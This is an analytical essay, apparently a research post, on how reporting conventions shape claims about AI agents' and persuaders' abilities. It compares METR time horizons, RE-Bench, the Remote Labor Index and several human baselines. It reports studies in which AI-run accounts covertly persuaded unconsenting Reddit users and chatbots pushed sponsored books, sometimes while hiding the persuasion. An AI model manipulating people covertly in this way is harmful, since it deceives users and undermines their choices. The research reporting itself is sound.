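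Estimates for the strongest agents became very imprecise. METR can place an agent on the scale only if the agent fails some tasks, and by early 2026 few such tasks were left. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR later marked all its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

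METR responded by adding much longer tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original study had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is largely a judgment about how long people would need.

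A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, which helps explain why benchmarks become too easy so quickly. If every task in a benchmark is ten times as long as the best agent's 50% horizon, and that agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the formula gives it a score of 12%. A year later, the best agent would score 50%, and a year after that 88%. If the designers instead replaced the benchmark each year with one whose tasks were ten times as long, the headline score would stay at 12%, even though agents would become able to do tasks a hundred times as long in two years.

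This growth is for tasks whose results a program can check. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment, with weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and that the staff considered none of the designs useful. That is an absolute standard, set by what METR could use in its own work. However, Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

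In another of these tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though AI has beaten champion debaters at changing listeners' minds. Both results compare AI with people, as most persuasion results do, so the difference can't come from one being relative and the other absolute. However, persuading a listener and judging an argument are separate skills. METR included few judgment tasks, so the results from those tasks are much weaker evidence than the time horizons, both of how capable the models are now and of how fast they are improving.

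Employers can also set the standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 46% in October. This was double the rate in March but far below what a week-long horizon would suggest.

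## The same results stated on the other scale

Researchers can see how much the reporting convention matters by restating results from the same system and data on the other scale. METR recorded how often people succeeded at its tasks, so analysts can compare agents with those people instead of with a fixed success rate. Several persuasion experiments recorded how many people changed their minds or followed advice, so their results can also be stated as raw success rates.

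### Time horizons with people as the standard

METR sets its 50% horizon without regard to how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers. METR had already fitted the same kind of curve to the testers' results as to the agents', so finding that length only required locating where the agent's curve crosses the testers'.

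Each curve has the form

chance of success = σ(α + β × log2 of the task length in minutes)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, α alone sets the chance of success on a one-minute task. β, which is negative, sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

For METR's human testers, α is 2.55 and β is −0.39. For GPT-5, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58. GPT-5's predicted success rate is therefore higher on one-minute tasks (98%, against 93% for the testers), but it falls faster as tasks get longer.

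A curve reaches 50% where the expression in brackets is zero, so

50% horizon = 2^(−α/β)

This gives a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 (the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR reported) and 98 minutes for the testers. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than the people who set its baseline, which a reader could not tell from GPT-5's figure alone.

The two curves cross where the expressions in brackets are equal:

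crossing point = 2^((human α − AI α) / (AI β − human β))

For GPT-5 the exponent is (2.55 − 4.1)/(−0.58 + 0.39), or about 8.2, which puts the crossing at a little under 300 minutes. The unrounded coefficients give 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Changing the standard was enough to roughly double its horizon, from 137 minutes to 269.

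The formula gives these predictions:

| Length of task for a person | METR's testers | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours 29 minutes | 36% | 36% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

At the crossing point, GPT-5 and the testers both fail almost two thirds of the time.

The post's main argument for the relative measure is that a fixed 50% threshold has no connection to what people can do. The testers' predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks is only 22%, so an agent that succeeded at 30% would outperform them and still miss METR's usual threshold. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so requiring 50% success at every length might exclude people as well as AI. According to the post, a competent person with enough time can finish a long, repetitive job but not necessarily a hard one, and METR's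 longer tasks may be harder as well as longer.

METR has played down its testers' success rates because it thinks their pay gave them too little reason to persist with long tasks. If so, the 22% is too low and the relative measure overstates how well AI performs compared with humans.

### How one estimate reached 444 billion minutes

The post's addendum applies the new measure to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR released after most of the post was finished. On METR's scale, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its curve crosses the testers' curve only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

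The crossing formula divides by the difference between the two slopes and uses the result as an exponent. That difference is close to zero, because Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40 and the testers had −0.38 or −0.39. The slope and 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 give it an α of about 3.27, which is 0.72 above the testers'. With that advantage, a slope difference of 0.02 puts the crossing at 2^36 minutes, or about 69 billion. A difference of 0.04 puts it at 2^18 minutes, or about six months, and a difference of 0.10 puts it at two and a half hours.

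Nobody can measure the slopes precisely enough to choose between these answers. At 444 billion minutes, the curves also predict only a few successes in a million attempts for both people and AI, so the exact crossing point has no practical meaning. The post warns against reading much into the figure.

The success rates used for the estimate are much less dramatic. According to the table, Opus 4.5 led the testers by 11 to 15 percentage points on tasks of 15 minutes to 16 hours, which is a substantial but ordinary advantage.

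The post also reports results for a stronger human baseline, in which people complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This baseline has the same human α but a gentler slope. With it, the crossing for Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does slightly better, at 39.4 minutes, although its 50% horizon is shorter than Opus 4.5's.

This fall also exaggerates the change in how the model compares with people. With the new human slope of about −0.26, people would complete 74% of one-hour tasks, against 71% for Opus 4.5. They would lead by 61% to 50% on tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes, and by 50% to 33% on 16-hour tasks. The model would therefore be almost level with people at one hour, although its human-parity horizon is only 35.9 minutes. The assumption about people still matters, because changing it turns the model's 11-point lead on the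 longest tasks into a 17-point deficit. Differences in success rates show this effect better than a crossing point that can move between minutes and millennia.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty also raises 80% horizons, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops.

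The post used slopes from before the correction. If the correct slope for Opus 4.5 were −0.45 and nothing else changed, the crossing would fall from more than 800,000 years to less than one year. The testers' curve may need a similar correction, which would raise the crossing again. Either way, a small statistical correction changes the relative horizon by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but the ordinary horizon by at most a fifth.

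A few failures on easy tasks can also make METR's curve much flatter, because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

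This weakens the case that Opus 4.5 had caught up with people on long tasks. A commenter on the post suspected that the model's gentle slope came partly from surprisingly poor results on tasks well below its horizon. The post's author replied that Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks, but still better than the testers.

METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Curves that shared a single slope across all AI models did best, which suggests that the differences between the models' estimated slopes are mostly noise. If people shared that slope too, the curves would never cross, and whichever had the longer 50% horizon would have the higher success rate at every task length. GPT-5's horizon was 1.4 times as long as the testers', and Opus 4.5's was about three times as long. These ratios are a safer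 summary of the comparison than either crossing point.

The unstable slopes also affect the post's forecasts. By the post's calculation, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extending these trends gave a relative horizon of one month by December 2026 and a 50% horizon of one month in November 2030. The second date already looks far too late. Faisal reported horizons of about a working week in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach a working month around the middle of 2027.

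The post also fitted a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity on a particular date, to estimate when AI would outperform people on tasks of every length. The date was 2 September 2026 using the testers' recorded results, 28 December 2026 if people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and 16 April 2027 if they complete 80%. If the hyperbolic curve is right, the assumed human success rate therefore makes little difference to the forecast. A statistical comparison strongly favoured that curve over exponential growth, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, but only after the post excluded the two oldest models. The post describes the result as sensitive to such choices, and the dates deserve less confidence than the finding that GPT-5 did better than the testers on tasks of a few hours.

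### Two hours or thirty-two

Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on the time allowed, even when the people, agents and tasks stay the same. Wijk and colleagues (2024) built RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, for METR. One problem is to make a program run faster, and another is to predict the best settings for training a large model from experiments on small ones. Agents and human experts worked on the same problems, and better solutions earned higher scores.

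When each side had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The agents found improvements quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time. Depending on the time limit, a report could accurately have described the AI of 2024 as superhuman, level with people or half as good.

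An absolute score would not have shown this reversal, because agents and experts both improved with more time. Relative reporting has this advantage only if the report states the time limit and preferably gives results for several limits.

The 2024 results no longer describe the best agents. METR includes five RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon tests, which score each attempt as a pass or a fail. Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of them every time and the other four at rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed those four at rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

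Those few problems also had a large effect on the absolute measure. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon without the public tasks, it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at problems that involve improving a measurable result.

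### A 99th-percentile persuader that usually fails

The covert field test on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView provides both a percentile and a success rate for the same persuader. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary by researchers at the University of Zurich, describes how AI-run accounts replied to people who posted opinions there between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers counted how often the poster awarded a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view.

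The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The generic replies used only the post. The personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model inferred from their earlier posts. The community-style replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

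| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | | |

Regular users were those with at least 30 comments in the year before the test, and the experts among them had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began.

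The best kind of reply failed 82% of the time and still put the AI at the 99th percentile, because the human baseline was so low. Restating the 18.0% in the other ways shows how much depends on the choice:

| Way of stating the result for personalised replies | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 18.0% |
| Lead over the human baseline | 15.3 points |
| Ratio to the human baseline | 6.7 |
| Win rate on deltas, with a tie as half a win | 58% |
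| Share of pairs won, without ties | 89% |
| Percentile among regular users | 99th |

The two win-rate figures differ so much because about 80% of random pairs would be ties, in nearly all of which neither reply received a delta. The AI would win 17.5% of all pairs and the human 2.2%. Excluding ties gives the AI a win rate of 89%, and a reader who saw only that figure would be unlikely to guess that most replies changed nobody's mind.

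GPT-5.4 completed 11.5% of the OS-Marathon jobs, compared with 82.6% for people. Both systems had success rates below 20%, and those rates differ far less than the systems' results relative to people. The persuader succeeded almost seven times as often as people did, and the agent about a seventh as often.

The high percentile survives some obvious objections. Replying quickly might have helped the AI, but the results held after the researchers accounted for the time between a post and each comment. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If the three groups were about equal in size and every reply to a deleted post had failed, the AI's overall success rate would still have been about 7%, more than twice the human baseline.

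The absolute figure has limits too. A delta means that a poster reconsidered or changed some part of their view, not that they switched sides. The 18% would also probably be lower among people who hadn't asked for an argument.

None of the posters had agreed to take part or knew that an AI was replying. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted. When the researchers disclosed the experiment in 2025, the forum's moderators objected to the deception, and the researchers decided not to publish their results formally. Other teams cannot properly repeat the test without the same deception, so it is likely to remain a rare measurement of AI persuasion among people who didn't know they were in a study.

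### Books chosen and advice followed

A shopping experiment produced success rates that look more like those of an agent benchmark. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

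| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Active persuasion that the chatbot tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

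The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had no clear effect. Active persuasion added about 41 points to that baseline, which means it swayed roughly half of the 80% who would otherwise have chosen something else. The comparison with the chatbot's neutral list is the most informative, because the interface and the order of the books were the same. Persuasion alone added 34 points there. The labels did not reduce its effect by a statistically significant amount.

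The 61.2% happens to match the 61% that o3-mini scored on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's internal tools. We can't infer from this that the two skills are equally mature, because a random choice scores 20% in the book experiment, while random changes to a large program would fix almost nothing. Neither figure includes a human baseline. A good bookseller might have sold the sponsored titles more often than the chatbot did, or less often.

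Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, to measure how much they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. If about 35% of people kept their book, whether or not it was sponsored, then about 21 in 100 would have kept a sponsored book over a dollar after active persuasion, compared with about 8 in 100 after using the search page. The ratio between the two groups is the same as before, but the success rates are about a third as high. When people then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about another 5 points in each group that had faced active persuasion.

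*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing human baseline for a different kind of influence. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers, who were other participants, 65% of the time.

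The AI's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the human rate, or 1.3 times as high. Human advisers failed about twice as often as the AI, 35% of the time against 17%. If an AI and a human adviser were paired at random and only one succeeded, it would be the AI about 72% of the time. A journalist could use the same data to call the AI "slightly more trusted" or "half as likely to be ignored."

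The rate for AI advisers also varied widely with the conditions. In other experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People without that feedback followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Depending on the AI's track record and the feedback, the rate therefore varied by up to 46 points, far more than the 18-point difference between AI and people. This is a good reason to report a human baseline from the same conditions, as Jones and colleagues did in their fourth experiment.

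Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI converted 48% of opponents, while the human groups converted 24% to 34%. In all three experiments with a human baseline, AI persuaders succeeded more often than people, by 14 to 24 percentage points, but the AI persuaders' raw success rates ranged from 18% to 83%.

### Two tests of paid work

For agents, two tests of professional work seem to use different reporting conventions. GDPval, from OpenAI, compares AI output with work by professionals. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reports the share of freelance projects that an agent completes acceptably, called the automation rate.

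GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal briefs, sales forecasts and slide decks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in autumn 2025, and the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year.

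The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. When the test appeared in autumn 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

In the same season, AI came close to human parity at professional work in one test and was almost useless in the other. Both tests use people's work as the standard, so the difference between the results isn't one of relative versus absolute reporting. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

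The kind of work explains more of the difference. The instructions and attached files for GDPval's tasks contain everything the model needs. Transformer notes that models did less well in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants. The freelance projects are much longer, and many require skilled use of design software. In one, the agent has to turn a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements into a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom.

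Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

Parity on this scale could be much lower than 100%. Suppose a second professional of equal skill did all the projects and the judges preferred each person's work equally often. The second professional would score 50% with no ties, or 60% with ties on a fifth of the projects. Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would then be between 9 and 19 points below parity, rather than 59. If the judges instead ask only whether a client would accept the work, most professionals might pass, and Fable 5.2 would be further below parity. Having a second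 group of freelancers do the same projects would show what score represents parity.

The choice of judge can distort the figures too. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, which ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score. This would have raised its 6.3% to nearly 19%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which today's AI systems do badly.

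Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show that even one employer can produce very different absolute figures. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the points on the marking scheme. But none of the six models Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for Epoch's staff.

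### Both skills on both scales

The table sets out the main results by skill and by convention.

| | Relative to people | Against a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Zurich test: 99th percentile of regular users. Hackenburg and colleagues: ahead of all five human groups. Jones and colleagues: 18 points ahead of human advisers | Zurich test: 18% of replies changed a view. Hackenburg and colleagues: 48% of opponents converted. Salvi and colleagues: 61% chose a sponsored book |
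| **Agency** | METR's tasks: Opus 4.5 is 11 to 15 points ahead of the testers. Remote Labor Index: Fable 5.2 at least equals the professional on 41% of projects. OS-Marathon: GPT-5.4 is 71 points behind people | METR's tasks: Opus 4.5 has a predicted 33% success rate on 16-hour tasks. AutomationBench: 54% of jobs completed. Epoch's own work: 65% of the points, but no model up to staff standard |

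The comparison that makes persuasion look far ahead sets the top left of this table beside the bottom right.

When both skills are measured against a fixed standard, the order can reverse. The Zurich system changed 18% of posters' views, well below the 54% task success rate. If persuasion is measured instead by the 48% of opponents converted or the 61% of sponsored books, the two skills look about equal. The two kinds of success aren't equivalent, so these figures don't show that agents are better than persuaders, but they remove the original reason for thinking agents were behind.

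The results are more uneven when AI is compared with people. Persuasion and agency can be roughly compared by how many percentage points AI's success rate is above or below people's on the same test. AI persuaders were 14 to 24 points ahead. Opus 4.5 was 11 to 15 points ahead on METR's mostly software-related tasks, so most of the gap between persuasion and agency disappears there, provided that the human testers really tried. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 would be 17 points behind at that length and the gap would return.

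On the freelance projects, Fable 5.2 is closer to professionals than its 41% score suggests, but probably still behind them. Even on the most favourable reading of the score, it would be below parity. On OS-Marathon, the gap between people and GPT-5.4 hardly changes, because people finished most of the jobs that GPT-5.4 failed. No result in the persuasion row shows people ahead.

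## Who the human comparison group is

How far an AI leads or trails people depends on which people the researchers tested. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and argued that researchers need to be more rigorous and more open about them. They based their recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline on measurement theory and on fields such as psychology, economics and political science, where researchers routinely measure differences between groups of people. They then condensed the recommendations into a checklist for the review.

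The plain-language summary of *Position* calls most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and others gave people and AI different tasks. Different tasks are harder to spot than a small sample, because both scores may appear under the same test name.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The score was 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the score and changed the test takers:

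| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. OpenAI did not document where its percentile came from, but the February chart gives nearly the same figure.

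There are no official percentiles for first-time test takers, so Martínez estimated a bell curve from their average score and from pass rates in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. The last row follows from these two figures. Of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 score lower than GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who pass.

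The same calculation works for any group that loses its weakest members, provided that the AI outscored all of them:

new percentile = (old percentile − share removed) / (1 − share removed)

GPT-4's score was 28 points above the most common pass mark, so it would have passed whether the other test takers were strong or weak.

The test conditions and grading differed too. People take the exam without books, but GPT-4 had learned from so much text that Martínez likens its attempt to an open-book exam. Official graders train on a shared set of essays and follow detailed guidelines. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with examples of good answers, and at first they did not grade blind.

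Even the multiple-choice score depended on how the testers prompted and configured the model. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer each question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and the best settings. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

### Forum members and crowd workers

Persuasion researchers have mostly compared AI with unpaid forum members or with crowd workers, who are seldom chosen for their skill at persuasion. This tends to raise the AI's relative standing, much as comparison with February test takers raised GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam.

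But a stronger comparison group does not always lower an AI's percentile by much. In the Zurich field test on Reddit, the three kinds of AI reply ranked 1, 2 and 13 percentile points lower among experts than among regular users. By the formula above, removing the weaker half of the regular users would have lowered the percentiles by 1, 2 and 12 points, so the experts were about as hard to beat as the better half of regular users.

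A lead in points depends more on the choice of opponents. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters was half its lead over random laypeople.

Unpaid writers can still be persuasive. People join r/ChangeMyView because they like to argue, and OpenAI chose persuasive replies for its human baseline, so these writers may well have been harder to beat than random adults.

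A bonus doesn't guarantee effort either. Anthropic paid its bonus only to the best writer, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs only to the top tenth of laypeople, so someone who expected to finish in the middle had little more to gain by trying hard. Liu and colleagues' quiz offers some reassurance, because Claude beat human persuaders who were paid for success.

### METR's testers

METR's human testers seem much harder to match. They are professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they usually start a task with no knowledge of the project, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers rather than experienced staff.

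Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how testers spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Testers also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection.

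One of METR's own software issues required adding simple comments to ten files. The software's maintainers needed less than five minutes, but a contractor took more than an hour and a half. The AI models of the time failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled with METR's issues because they didn't know the tools or techniques in the code, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. An agent and a contractor with the same success rate may therefore be good at different parts of the job.

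The way METR paid its testers may also have distorted the results. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Testers who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time testers had spent on it. The fastest tester received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that same average time.

Suppose a tester earns $80 an hour attempting a task that takes four hours on average, plus $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest. Witkin argues that a tester who didn't expect to be the fastest would earn more by working slowly.

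Kwa and colleagues suspect the pay instead encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The researchers had expected the testers' 50% horizon to be about eight hours, the most time METR paid for on each task, but it was an hour and a half.

People who succeed slowly make a task look longer, which lengthens the agents' time horizons. People who give up early lower the human success rate, which makes agents look better by comparison. Giving up early can also shorten the agents' time horizons, because METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

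METR (2026) defends leaving out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The alternative is to treat a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

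The table shows how several features of the baseline are likely to affect the agents' horizons.

| Feature of METR's baseline | Likely effect on agents' horizons |
|---|---|
| Testers have little knowledge of the project | Longer than with experienced staff |
| Pay by the hour | Longer, if testers work slowly |
| Failed attempts left out of the times | Shorter |
| Geometric instead of arithmetic mean of the times | Shorter, by about a fifth |
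| AI tools allowed on RE-Bench, which raises the pass mark | Shorter |

The small number of testers is another weakness. Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, often by the same people, recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR treated the resulting times as exact when it calculated its confidence intervals. Witkin expected the uncertainty in those times to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals widened by only 14%.

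An error that affects every task in the same direction would distort the horizons more. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from just over two hours to eleven and a half.

The growth trend is more reliable than the horizons. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Witkin objects that the errors may differ between short and long tasks, since experts might save far more time on the long ones. In that case, horizons would be growing more slowly than METR reports. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

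For the shortest and longest tasks, the baseline is less like a measurement of outside professionals. METR's own employees did the tasks that take less than a minute, and METR dropped any that more than one of them had failed, so their 95% success rate is partly a result of that selection. Some longer tasks had no successful human attempt. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one of these, which the contributor had designed. METR's estimate of its length rested mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor trusted the playtester but distrusted an arrangement in which both of them earned more if that number was higher.

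### A person, or a person with AI?

Many professionals now use AI at work, so researchers have to decide whether people in the human baseline may use it too. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tests how well agents and people build AI systems for businesses. One of its seven tasks is to build a system that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts and company policy. The builder interviews a simulated client, who gives details only when asked. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The study compared them with an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8.

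To the extent that participants used the assistant, the experiment compared Opus 4.8 alone with Opus 4.8 plus a person. It can show what a person still adds, but not whether AI has matched an unaided worker. In interviews with the client, people drew out 83% of the requirements and Opus 4.8 59%, so asking good questions may be part of what a person adds.

Averaged over the seven tasks, the results were close:

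| Builder | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stronger of the two people on each task | 66 |
| Both people | 58 |
| Agent | 54 |
| Weaker of the two people on each task | 49 |

The agent beat the weaker person on four tasks but the stronger person on only one. With so few participants, replacing one could have changed which side was ahead. The agent's scores also exclude attempts that didn't produce a successful build.

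An AI-assisted baseline also goes out of date when the assistant improves. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they needed only about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6. If METR measured task length by how long assisted people take, this eight-hour task would become a 4.4-hour task, and an agent's horizon on such tasks would fall by almost half even though the agent was no worse.

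An unassisted baseline is getting harder to collect because fewer people are willing to work without AI. METR (2026) found that more programmers were declining to join its study of AI's effect on their productivity for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes affected who took part. The people who still volunteer may be more or less skilled than a typical programmer.

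*WeirdML Time Horizons* recruits no human participants for its baseline and instead uses a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. This keeps the definition of the comparison group fixed, but replaces measured human times with estimates. For METR's original tasks, Kwa and colleagues banned AI tools on most of the longer tasks but allowed them on the RE-Bench research problems.

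A company deciding whether to give a job to an agent should compare it with staff who have their usual tools, including AI, but testing whether AI has reached human ability requires people who work without it. If people may use AI in an agent test but not in a persuasion test, the agent faces stronger competition. Hackenburg and colleagues had their human persuaders write without AI, whereas Srivastava and colleagues gave their human participants an AI assistant. This difference may partly explain why AI has a large lead in persuasion but is nearly tied with people at building business systems.

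### Matching the two baselines

Differences in the comparison groups' expertise alone can make two equal skills look far apart. Suppose an AI is better than 90% of adults at both persuasion and office work. Researchers compare it with random adults on persuasion and with professionals on office work, where the professionals are all in the top fifth of adults. By the formula from the bar exam, the AI is at the 90th percentile in persuasion and the 50th in office work. A report could then call it superhuman at persuasion and average at office work.

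A fair comparison of the two skills would therefore need baselines that match in expertise, incentives, time and tools. For fundraising and programming, they might look like this:

| Requirement | Persuasion | Agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Fundraisers with about five years' experience, who know the charity | Programmers with about five years' experience, who know the software |
| Incentives | Their normal wage, plus a fixed percentage for meeting a donation target | Their normal wage, plus the same percentage for work that passes |
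| Time | The normal length of an appeal, with normal preparation | The normal length of the job, with normal preparation |
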